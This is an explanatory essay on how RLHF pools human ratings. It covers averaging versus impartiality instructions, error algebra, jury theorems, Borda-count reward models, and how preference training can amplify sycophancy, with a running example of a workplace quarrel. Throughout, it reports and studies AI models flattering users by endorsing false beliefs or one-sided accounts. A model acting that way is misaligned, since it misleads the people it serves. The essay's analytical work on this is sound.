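# Averaging Many Raters or Asking Each Rater to Be Impartial

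## Human approval as a training signal and two ways to correct it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's approval. Raters compare a model's answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to predict what raters will like, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score well on the prediction. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write down beforehand what makes an answer good, as with advice or tone. But approval is a flawed measure of quality because people tire, take sides, enjoy flattery and like to hear that they were right. These weaknesses affect the training along with their sounder judgments. Two common remedies are to combine verdicts from many raters and to ask each rater to judge from a general or better informed standpoint instead of their own.

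### How approval becomes a training target

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. It gains a great deal of knowledge this way but doesn't develop a habit of answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a raw model's continuation of "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name, then continues with fragments about senators, gambling law and the calendar. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers until it answers a question instead of continuing the text.

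Approval enters at the next stage, when the model produces several answers to one prompt and a rater, either a person or an AI model acting as judge, says which is better. Choosing the better of two answers is called a preference comparison. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert explains, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Many rating screens offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but training commonly keeps only the winner, so slight and strong preferences can leave the same record. The winning answer may also be wrong, since the rater only judged it better than the alternative, and both could be incorrect.

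Training requires judgements on far more answers than people could read, so the reward model stands in for the raters. It is usually an adapted copy of the language model. It takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, and developers fit it to the raters' comparisons so that the answers they preferred tend to get higher numbers. In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to where it started. The score is only a proxy for what people want, and optimising hard for it produces answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

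One variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but it depends on the raters just as much. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the comparisons, reward models and safety policies, so a bias in the raters' judgements has many chances to affect the model. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace human approval with an automatic check of the result. Approval matters most where no such check exists, such as in advice about other people.

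OpenAI's InstructGPT made this recipe the standard one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report hiring about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and the reward model used about 33,000 prompts. The judgments of a few dozen people shaped a model meant for a very large public. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with human values more broadly.

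Ratings can come from contractors, users or AI judges. Chat products collect ratings from users through thumbs-up buttons or by showing two answers side by side and asking which is better. Lambert estimates that one preference costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI judge. Users who rate answers to their own questions have a stake in what the answers say. A contractor who reads the exchange afterwards gives a third-party rating and usually has no such stake. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with raising the question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers.

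### A quarrel with a colleague

Suppose a user asks an AI model whether they were wrong to send a colleague an angry email and copy in the whole team. The colleague had presented their joint project to management without naming the user. The user mentions in passing that they had skipped both meetings where the two were supposed to plan the presentation.

The model produces two answers, and a rater has to choose between them. The supportive answer tells the user that the colleague stole the credit and that anyone would have been furious. The critical answer agrees that the colleague should have named the user, but adds that copying in the team humiliated the colleague in public and that the missed meetings played a part. Suppose a fair-minded person who knew both people and all the facts would put some of the blame on the user and prefer the critical answer.

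The case is ordinary. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) lists managing interpersonal tensions and drafting sensitive messages among the things people now use AI systems for. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They had 800 people recall a real conflict from their own lives and discuss it over eight turns with a chatbot set either to affirm the person's conduct or not to affirm it. Each participant used only one of the two chatbots, whereas the rater in the example sees both answers and picks one.

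### Four things that can be wrong with a verdict

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by the psychologist Kahneman with Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates two kinds of error with a shooting range, where teams of five fire one shot each at a target. A team whose shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye is biased, perhaps because the sight on its rifle is bent. A team whose shots scatter all around the bull's-eye is noisy. From the back of the target, where only the holes are visible, the scatter is just as plain, but nobody can tell whether a tight cluster is in the right place. A developer with a file of ratings is in the same position. The developer can see where raters disagree but, without some idea of what the verdict should have been, can't tell a mistake they all make from a correct consensus.

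Noise is error that varies from rater to rater or from moment to moment with no common direction. Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, describes judges who sentence defendants guilty of the same crime to one month, one year or seven years. In the quarrel, noise occurs when one tired rater skims the message, misses the line about the skipped meetings and picks the supportive answer, while another tired rater clicks the wrong button and picks the critical one. Not every disagreement is noise, though. Kahneman defines noise in the interview as unwanted variability, and adds that nobody should want all film reviewers to be identical. If two raters differ over the quarrel, the spread of their ratings cannot show whether they are making errors or expressing different values.

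Factional bias is a lean that one group of raters shares and another group lacks or opposes. When a referee awards a late penalty, supporters of one club see a foul and supporters of the other see a dive. Among raters of the quarrel, those who manage teams might side with the colleague and those who have had their work taken might side with the user. The wording of the task can also divide raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Raters who take it to mean supportive will share a lean towards the supportive answer while applying their standard faithfully.

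A shared bias pushes nearly everyone's judgment in the same direction. If identical chocolates are served from a plain box and a handsome one, most guests may well think the ones from the handsome box taste better. Lambert names length and formatting habits among the features that can sway raters this way. The quarrel involves a less obvious shared bias, because every rater has read the user's account and none has heard from the colleague. Hiring more raters doesn't correct it, since each new one reads the same message.

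Self-agreement bias is a rater's tendency to favour the answer that matches their own view or interest. For example, a man who has set his heart on a particular car asks two friends about it and decides that the one who said "buy it" knows more about cars. In the quarrel, the bias appears when the user is also the rater and prefers the supportive answer because it clears them of blame. The colleague could bring the same quarrel to the same model and would want the opposite verdict, but their opposed interests never apply to the same pair of answers because each person rates only their own conversation. Both give higher ratings to answers that take the asker's side, so a reward model fitted to both sets of ratings can learn to favour such answers.

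The fault in the trained model that corresponds to this rater bias is sycophancy, a tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants to hear even when it is wrong. Researchers define it more or less broadly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, formally analyze only agreement with a false belief that the prompt states or implies. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes wider uses of the word, such as endorsing what users did in personal conflicts and failing to question how they frame a request for advice. The wider uses are needed because the supportive answer may contain no false statement and still leave the user with the wrong idea of what happened.

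AI judges have a different mixture of these faults. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, while AI preference data is the reverse. This is useful for comparing the two sources, but it doesn't mean human raters are unbiased. The same book lists sycophancy and a taste for wordiness among the problems that human preferences can pass on to a model.

### Pooling and instruction

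Pooling combines raters' verdicts without changing how each rater judges. A developer might show the two answers about the quarrel to eleven people and keep the majority's choice, or ask for scores and take the mean. Fitting a reward model is also pooling, even when only one person has rated each pair, because the developer fits a single scoring rule to everyone's choices. No rater has to be fair or even think about fairness. The hope is that the raters' errors differ and cancel out, leaving a sound judgment. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, one unstated assumption of the standard method is that combining raters' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree.

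Instruction is meant to change each verdict before the rater gives it. It usually takes the form of guidelines, which are written directions on what standard to apply and from whose standpoint. For the quarrel, raters might be asked to judge as someone who knows both people and owes nothing to either. This is an impartial standpoint, which sets aside the rater's own interests, loyalties and closeness to the case. Raters might instead be asked which answer the user would be glad of in a month, knowing the colleague's version, which is an informed standpoint. Either way, the correction can work with a single rater, but it depends on whether the rater can follow the guidelines, and it gives a good deal of power to whoever writes them.

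A panel of judges voting on a case is roughly like averaging many raters, while sentencing guidelines are roughly like asking each rater to be impartial. In Nesterak's interview, Kahneman explains that judges disliked the American guidelines because they regard their individual sense of justice as the proper measuring instrument. Raters of AI answers might make the same complaint about being told to be impartial, and with some reason, if the purpose of asking them was to find out what they think. Averaging serves that purpose better because it preserves more of what they think, including whatever is wrong with it.

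Most real projects use some of both corrections. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for each task, trained the contractors at the start and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They had also chosen the contractors partly for how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own, which is a third way to shape verdicts. They then pooled the contractors' comparisons to train one reward model. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method is similar but uses an AI judge, which reads a written principle before comparing two answers. Developers fit a reward model to its choices. When such a project succeeds, developers can't tell from the success alone which correction was responsible.

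The idea that approval needs correcting is much older than machine learning. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume held that moral judgment grows out of feelings of approval and blame, which are partial at first. People warm more readily to a friend than to a stranger, and they resent an injury to themselves more than the same injury to somebody far away. For Hume, such a feeling becomes a moral judgment only after the person sets aside their private situation and considers the case from a position that others can share, which he called the general point of view. The user who is furious with the colleague, for example, would have to look at the quarrel as other people could before the anger counted as moral blame. Hume's readers disagree about what makes the corrected judgment right. On one reading, it is the agreement of many people who have each corrected their own partiality,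 so Hume's remedy would combine instruction and pooling.

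## What averaging removes from a set of ratings

Averaging many raters is easier to analyse than asking each rater to be impartial, because its effect depends on how the raters' errors relate to one another and not on how the raters think. A few lines of algebra show which errors shrink as a developer adds raters and which remain.

### The error of an average

Suppose that an answer has a true quality q, the score that a fair and fully informed judge would give it. Each rater's score is this quality plus two kinds of error:

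rating = q + b + e

The first error, b, is the bias that all raters share. The second, e, is the rater's individual error, which averages zero over many answers and has variance (average squared size) σ². Individual errors may be correlated between raters. If the correlation ρ between two raters' individual errors is zero, knowing that one rater scored an answer too high doesn't help predict the other's error. If ρ is positive, raters tend to be too generous or too harsh on the same answers.

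When n raters score one answer, their average contains the whole of q and the whole of b, because every rater supplies the same amount of each. Only the individual errors can cancel. The variance of their sum has n terms of size σ², one for each rater, and n(n − 1) terms of size ρσ², one for each rater paired with each of the others. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

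Adding the square of the bias gives the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the pooled score and the true quality:

mean squared error = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With b = 0.5, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the parts add up as follows.

| Raters | Shared bias, b² | Correlated error, σ²ρ | Independent error, σ²(1 − ρ)/n | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
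| 10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.0008 | about 0.45 |

Averaging can reduce the error by at most 0.80, and averaging ten raters reduces it by 0.72. Adding another 990 raters removes nearly all of the remaining 0.08, but the error never falls below 0.45, however many raters are added.

The same formula covers preference comparisons if q stands for how much better one answer is than the other. In the example of the quarrel with the colleague, suppose the critical answer is better by 0.3, but raters share a lean of 0.5 towards the supportive one. As more raters are added, the average approaches 0.2 in favour of the supportive answer. The critical answer still sometimes wins by luck with a handful of raters, but almost never with a thousand whose errors are independent.

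Averaging leaves two terms, the shared bias and the correlated error. The shared bias is present in every conversation, as when raters always favour the answer that takes the user's side. The correlated error changes from one conversation to the next. For example, every rater might sympathise with a user who writes well and be put off by one who writes clumsily. Adding raters reduces neither term. Collecting more conversations does help with the correlated error, because a reward model fitted to thousands of them can average out errors that go in different directions, unless those errors follow something the reward model can detect, such as fluent writing. The reward model still learns the shared bias, because it goes in the same direction every time.

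### Panels that are smaller than they look

Correlation between raters reduces a panel's effective number of raters, which is the number of independent raters whose average would be equally noisy. For n raters, this number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), and the variance of the average is σ² divided by it. At ρ = 0.2, ten raters are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones. However many raters are added, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is five in this case.

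Researchers have measured this for AI judges, which can vote on thousands of questions with known answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, on 1,133 pairs of answers, with the better one marked by a reference label. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. More accurate judges shared more of their mistakes. Three leading models from different companies chose correctly on 91 to 93% of pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

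In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found them worth about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, and the best single judge did as well. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of items. A panel with a similar amount of correlation can do better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes, but together they outperformed each one alone.

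People seem to share fewer errors. Kohli roughly estimates, treating people as interchangeable, that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. But that study took whatever most of 100 people chose as the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct.

### Factions and recruitment

A factional bias acts like a shared bias whose size depends on who is in the pool. If a share w of the raters lean by a towards the supportive answer and the rest lean by c towards the critical one, the average lean is wa − (1 − w)c, which is zero only when wa = (1 − w)c.

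Suppose people who have had their work taken rate one point too far towards the user, and managers rate one point too far towards the colleague. In an evenly split pool, these biases cancel. If 70% of the pool comes from the first group, the average is biased by 0.4 points towards the user, which adds 0.16 to the mean squared error. Recruiting ten times as many raters from the same source leaves this bias unchanged. An even split does not cancel the biases if one group's bias is larger than the other's. If the second group is unbiased, adding more of its members reduces the overall bias but does not eliminate it.

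To balance a pool of raters properly, a developer would need to know how far each faction leans from the fair verdict, but the ratings were supposed to reveal that verdict in the first place. Most developers can at best balance the pool on visible traits such as age, country or occupation and hope that these traits predict how raters lean.

Quality control can unbalance a pool of raters further. OpenAI preferred InstructGPT contractors who agreed with its researchers, which made the pool more likely to share any lean the researchers had. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data labelling, argues that removing raters who disagree with the rest improves the usual agreement statistics, and that developers can then mistake the resulting consensus for good data.

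Majority voting discards more of a minority's view than averaging does. If 60% of raters lean one point one way and 40% lean one point the other way, the average shifts by 0.2 points toward the larger group, while a majority vote on a close question goes entirely that group's way. This would matter little if the minority were just careless. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) checked this for posts that raters had labelled as hateful or merely offensive. The raters had also marked the words that justified their labels. Pairs who chose different labels overlapped in the words they marked about as much as pairs who chose the same label (0.59 against 0.57, where 1 means identical markings). Raters who disagreed had evidently noticed the same words but drawn the line between offensive and hateful in different places. Some of the disagreement may still have been noise, but inattentive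 reading is a poor explanation for most of it. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of labels for sexist posts in Arabic, also cites earlier evidence from language-inference tasks that disagreement persists as more ratings are collected and that noise alone cannot explain it.

### Condorcet's theorem and its reversal

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a majority. His jury theorem assumes that voters choose independently between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter has the same probability of choosing correctly. If that probability is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties). For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority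 of a group of 101 about 98%.

The theorem also works in reverse. Owen, Grofman and Feld state that when p is below one half, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero as the group grows. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of eleven is right about 25% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 2%. A larger group more reliably picks the answer its members tend to favour, whether or not that answer is correct. So if raters share a lean towards the worse of two answers, and that lean outweighs the real difference between them, adding raters makes the majority more likely to choose the worse answer.

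Vote counts do not show which case applies. Goodin and Estlund, in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, point out that under the theorem's assumptions a 60–40 result implies an average competence of either 0.60 or 0.40. If 60% of raters choose the supportive answer, a developer has to decide on other grounds whether raters are good at judging quarrels.

The independence condition is hard to meet because raters who never speak to each other can still have correlated votes when common causes affect them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared concepts and shared conditions such as heat and noise as common causes. One repair is to require independence only among raters who face the same evidence, so that the evidence's shared effect on them no longer counts as dependence. But this makes the competence condition harder to satisfy,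 since some evidence is misleading and most people who see it will be wrong.

Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on four fifths of prompts and 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the user has told a one-sided story. Each rater is right 70% of the time overall. A very large panel is right on nearly all the straightforward prompts and wrong on nearly all the one-sided ones, so its overall accuracy levels off at 80%. The developer sees a better average, but accuracy on one-sided stories has fallen from 30% to almost zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very large group is in general about as good as its evidence.

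All of this assumes that one option is correct. If two raters disagree because they value kindness and candour differently, there may be no correct option, in which case the vote measures only which value is more common among the raters.

### What different pooling methods did for forecasters

Forecasting is a cleaner test of pooling than rating answers, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) analysed four years of geopolitical forecasts from a tournament sponsored by the research branch of the US intelligence community. Thousands of people gave probabilities for hundreds of events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months. The analysis covered yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days. Some participants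 worked alone and some in teams, with or without a tutorial in probability. Each year the organisers also put the most accurate 2%, whom they called superforecasters, into groups of their own.

The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The study then used a statistical model to divide each method's improvement over individual forecasters into less bias, less noise and better use of information.

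Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. For forecasts that untrained individuals made 30 days before the outcome, lower noise improved the Brier score by 0.07. Averaging also increased bias and lost information, which together worsened the score by 0.02, so the net gain was about 0.05. Bias increased because probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so errors near either end mostly move the average towards 50%. Converting the probabilities to an unbounded scale before averaging removed almost all of this effect. Raising the number of forecasters from 5 to 75 brought only small further gains.

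Averaging loses information because it treats every disagreement as noise. If one forecaster has read a relevant report and nine have not, the average dilutes what that forecaster knows. Something similar happens with the quarrel when one rater notices the line about the missed meetings and ten others skim past it.

More elaborate methods did better in this respect. A Bayesian method, which estimates how much of the disagreement is noise and how much comes from different information, improved all three parts, and about half of its gain came from lower noise. Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay a dollar if the event happens, also improved all three and gave the largest gain of any method that needs no record of past performance. The evidence for markets is more limited because it comes from two markets in the tournament's second year. The statistical methods hardly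 differed for superforecasters, presumably because these people already had most of the available information and their disagreement was mainly noise.

There is little reason to expect the same reductions in bias from ratings of AI answers. The untrained forecasters were biased partly because they stayed too close to 50%, and the Bayesian method typically pushes the pooled forecast away from 50%. That correction would not reduce a bias towards flattering answers. Markets reward traders for being right once the outcome is known, but no outcome will show which answer to the quarrel was better. The finding about simple averaging applies more readily to ratings, because it agrees with the algebra.

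### Reliable ratings can share a bias

Developers usually cannot measure accuracy, so they often measure reliability, which is how much raters' scores reflect differences between the answers rather than differences between the raters or the times when they judged. A reliability of 1 means another panel of the same kind would give exactly the same scores.

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured how reliability grows with the number of raters. They had 94 people in the United States score two AI answers for each of 100 conversations, on a scale from 1 to 100. Half read the answers and half heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. A single rater's reliability was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. Averaging about nine raters per answer raised reliability to 0.74 and 0.81, respectively. Three or four raters were enough for what researchers conventionally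 call moderate reliability.

These figures fit the earlier formula, since averaging removes the part of the error that differs between raters. They don't measure the part that raters share. If everyone adds ten points to long answers, the long answers come out ahead every time, and a second panel with the same taste gets the same result. A shared bias can even raise reliability, because it adds a difference between answers that all the raters agree on.

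In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, longer answers got higher scores from both panels, and the effect was stronger in text. The two panels picked the same winner on only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance, although the words were identical and each panel was fairly reliable by the usual standard. Agreement rose when the researchers counted only the clearer wins, so some of the mismatches were near ties. Both panels could also be right if a good spoken answer differs from a good written one. But if the words alone settle which answer is better, one panel or the other chose wrongly on each of the remaining 47 prompts.

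### What a reward model learns from raters who disagree

A reward model is trained on comparisons pooled across raters instead of on averaged scores. The usual fitting method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every answer a score and predicts the outcome of a comparison from the gap between two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of winning, and if they differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance. The method assumes that all raters judge answers on the same scale with some random error, so it can't represent two groups that want different things.

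*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when such groups exist, the method's fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the share of comparisons it would win against the other candidate answers, averaged over those answers and over the raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer must equal the answer's actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. The predicted rate always rises with the score, so ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model free to give each answer any score.

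The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose the model also produces a harsh answer to the quarrel, which blames the user for everything. Sixty per cent of raters prefer the supportive answer, then the critical one, then the harsh one. The other 40% prefer the critical answer, then the harsh one, then the supportive one.

| Answer | Wins against supportive | Wins against critical | Wins against harsh | Average |
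|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Critical | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Harsh | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The critical answer gets the highest score, although most raters prefer the supportive one when they see just those two. If the harsh answer, which no rater ranks first, had not been a candidate, the supportive answer would have won.

Comparisons also leave out how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users, mostly from richer families, say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users find the information a slight nuisance and lose one point each, while the other 20% gain ten points each. Including it benefits users by 1.2 points on average, but it loses the comparison by 80 to 20, so the reward model learns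 to leave it out. Pooled comparisons give the same ranking as average benefit when disagreement is noise that affects every answer alike. In general, though, the researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

The researchers also tested a real mixture of standards, using a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged some answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. On prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness ratings preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, compared with 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness ratings and 25% for one trained on both. As a partial remedy, the researchers used a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which keeps disagreement between raters visible. Choosing by the low end of that range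 reduced the 25% rate to 13% in the best case, with only a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

Work from 2025 and 2026 describes further complications. Some developers reduce each pair to a majority verdict before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. In the table above, this changes the winner to the supportive answer, which wins both of its contests. Their survey also describes a problem with near-duplicates. A language model may phrase one answer in a dozen ways, and each version counts as another opponent, so the scores depend partly on how often the model repeated itself. Giving less weight to answers that have many close variants reduces the problem, but someone must decide when two answers count as close.

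Real reward models also cannot score every answer independently, because they have to generalise to answers that nobody has rated. The survey reports a proof that, for a simple class of such models, the fitted scores can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that a suitable reweighting of the comparisons can make the scores follow unanimous preferences.

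Majority preferences can also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that the single answer with the highest Borda count then represents the group badly. Nash learning from human feedback trains the model to do at least as well as any alternative in head-to-head comparisons, instead of scoring answers on a single scale. This can mean varying its answers. Halpern and colleagues report that this method has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average benefit when each rater supplies one comparison. They also describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to learn how preferences are distributed among the raters, while one is not.

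*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement. This may be sensible when two factions are quarrelling, but not when the disagreement is about the needs of low-income students. Changing the voting rule does not remove a bias that all the raters share. If every rater prefers the most flattering answer to each of the others, that answer wins under the Borda count, the Copeland rule and Nash learning.

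## Raters who favour agreement with themselves

Pooling ratings from two equal factions cancels their self-agreement bias only when both factions judge answers to the same prompts. Users who rate their own conversations judge answers to different prompts, so the bias remains however many of them take part.

Suppose the user and the colleague each ask the model who was at fault, and each gets the same two answers, one blaming the sender of the email and the other blaming the presenter. Each picks the answer that blames the other person. After thousands of such quarrels, each answer has won half its comparisons, so a reward model given only the answers would score them equally.

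The prompt, however, shows who is asking, and the raters always prefer the answer that clears the asker of blame. A reward model that takes the prompt into account can therefore predict every choice with one rule, "agree with whoever is asking". In the earlier error formula, the raters' leans oppose each other if a developer sorts the answers by whom they blame, but form a shared bias if the developer sorts them by whether they support the asker.

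### From comparisons to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues worked out when a reward model learns this rule from ratings. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and divide the possible answers into agreeing answers, which endorse the belief, and correcting answers, which don't. The reward gap for a prompt is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers, weighting each answer by how often the language model gives it before preference training. If the gap is positive, the reward model favours agreement with a mistaken user.

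Only mixed pairs, in which raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, can create this gap. A comparison between two agreeing answers may teach the reward model about style or length, but it carries no information about whether raters like agreement. The researchers therefore define a mixed-pair bias statistic. For each mixed pair, let p be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the statistic is the average log-odds of that preference:

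B = average of ln[p / (1 − p)] over all mixed pairs

The log-odds are zero when raters are evenly split, positive when they prefer the agreeing answer and negative when they prefer the correcting one.

The first theorem linking the reward gap to B is that the gap is positive exactly when B is positive. The theorem assumes that raters' preferences fit the model used to learn the reward, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference between their rewards. Averaging the log-odds over mixed pairs therefore gives the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones, which is the reward gap.

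The reward model can favour correction even when raters prefer agreeing answers most of the time. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but in the tenth it is so fawning that 99% of raters reject it. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are +0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth, so their average, B, is about −0.09, and the reward model slightly favours correction.

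Real preferences rarely fit Bradley–Terry exactly, least of all when raters belong to opposed camps. A second theorem covers this case. Let ε be the average error in the fitted win probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose the true and fitted probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then:

reward gap ≥ B − ε / [δ(1 − δ)]

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the amount subtracted is about 0.22. A mixed-pair bias of 0.85 then guarantees a gap of at least 0.63, while a bias of 0.2 guarantees nothing.

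### How training amplifies the gap

In the ideal case, the last stage of training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement with false beliefs rises exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. When optimisation is weak, this depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. Strong optimisation gives the highest-scoring answers much more weight, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if correcting answers have the higher average reward.

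In the simplest case, raters prefer agreement 70% of the time, so every agreeing answer scores 0.85 more than every correcting one. Suppose the model agrees with mistaken users half the time before this stage. At β = 1 it ends up agreeing 70% of the time, which matches the raters' preference, but this rises to about 84% at β = 2 and about 97% at β = 4. The result also depends on the starting rate, so a model that agrees only 1% of the time beforehand rises to about 2% at β = 1.

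To find out how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions with known answers and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then drew several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, drawing more answers increased agreement on prompts where the agreeing answers had the higher average score and reduced it where the correcting answers did.

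The reward models did favour correction on most prompts. But these were questions of fact, and a rater is freer to follow their sympathies when two people have fallen out over an email. The experiment also didn't trace the reward models' scores back to individual raters, so it doesn't show how much of the tilt came from raters favouring answers that agreed with them.

The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for every answer that agrees with the user when the user is wrong. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement, which is 0.85 in the simple case above. To apply it, a developer has to detect agreement reliably and know when the user is wrong. The penalty does not remove any sycophancy the model had before training.

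Models may already be considerably sycophantic before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In a still later stage, which rewarded automatically checkable results instead of preferences, one model, OLMo 3, went from agreeing with users' stated opinions 82% of the time to 94%. These findings are compatible with the theorems, under which preference training can lower sycophancy as well as raise it, but they limit how much a developer can expect to gain from better raters alone.

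### Letting someone else rate the answers

If self-agreement is the cause, one remedy is to have other people rate the answers. Suppose users who ask about quarrels like the one over the email fall into two equal camps, those who side with senders and those who side with presenters. Each user sees a supportive answer and a critical one, and prefers the supportive answer 70% of the time. An outside rater from the user's own camp also prefers it 70% of the time, but one from the opposite camp prefers it only 30% of the time.

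| Who rates the answers | Preference for the agreeing answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| The users themselves, in either camp | 70% | +0.85 |
| Outside raters, half from each camp | 50% | 0 |
| Outside raters, 80% from the user's camp | 62% | +0.49 |
| Outside raters, 20% from the user's camp | 38% | −0.49 |

A balanced panel of outside raters removes the tilt. If 80% of the raters share the user's mistake, the tilt is +0.49, because 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. The same panel tilts equally far against users in the other camp. An unbalanced panel trains the model to agree with the majority, which is ordinary factional bias, while users rating their own conversations train it to agree with whoever is asking. If the users are also split 80 to 20, the unbalanced panel's average tilt towards the asker is +0.29, about a third of the tilt from users' own ratings.

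Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models and language models become more sycophantic when trained on users' ratings of answers to their own prompts than when trained on independent raters' judgments. Nobody seems to have published a direct test. Such a test would have users and independent raters rate the same answers, then train a separate model on each set of ratings.

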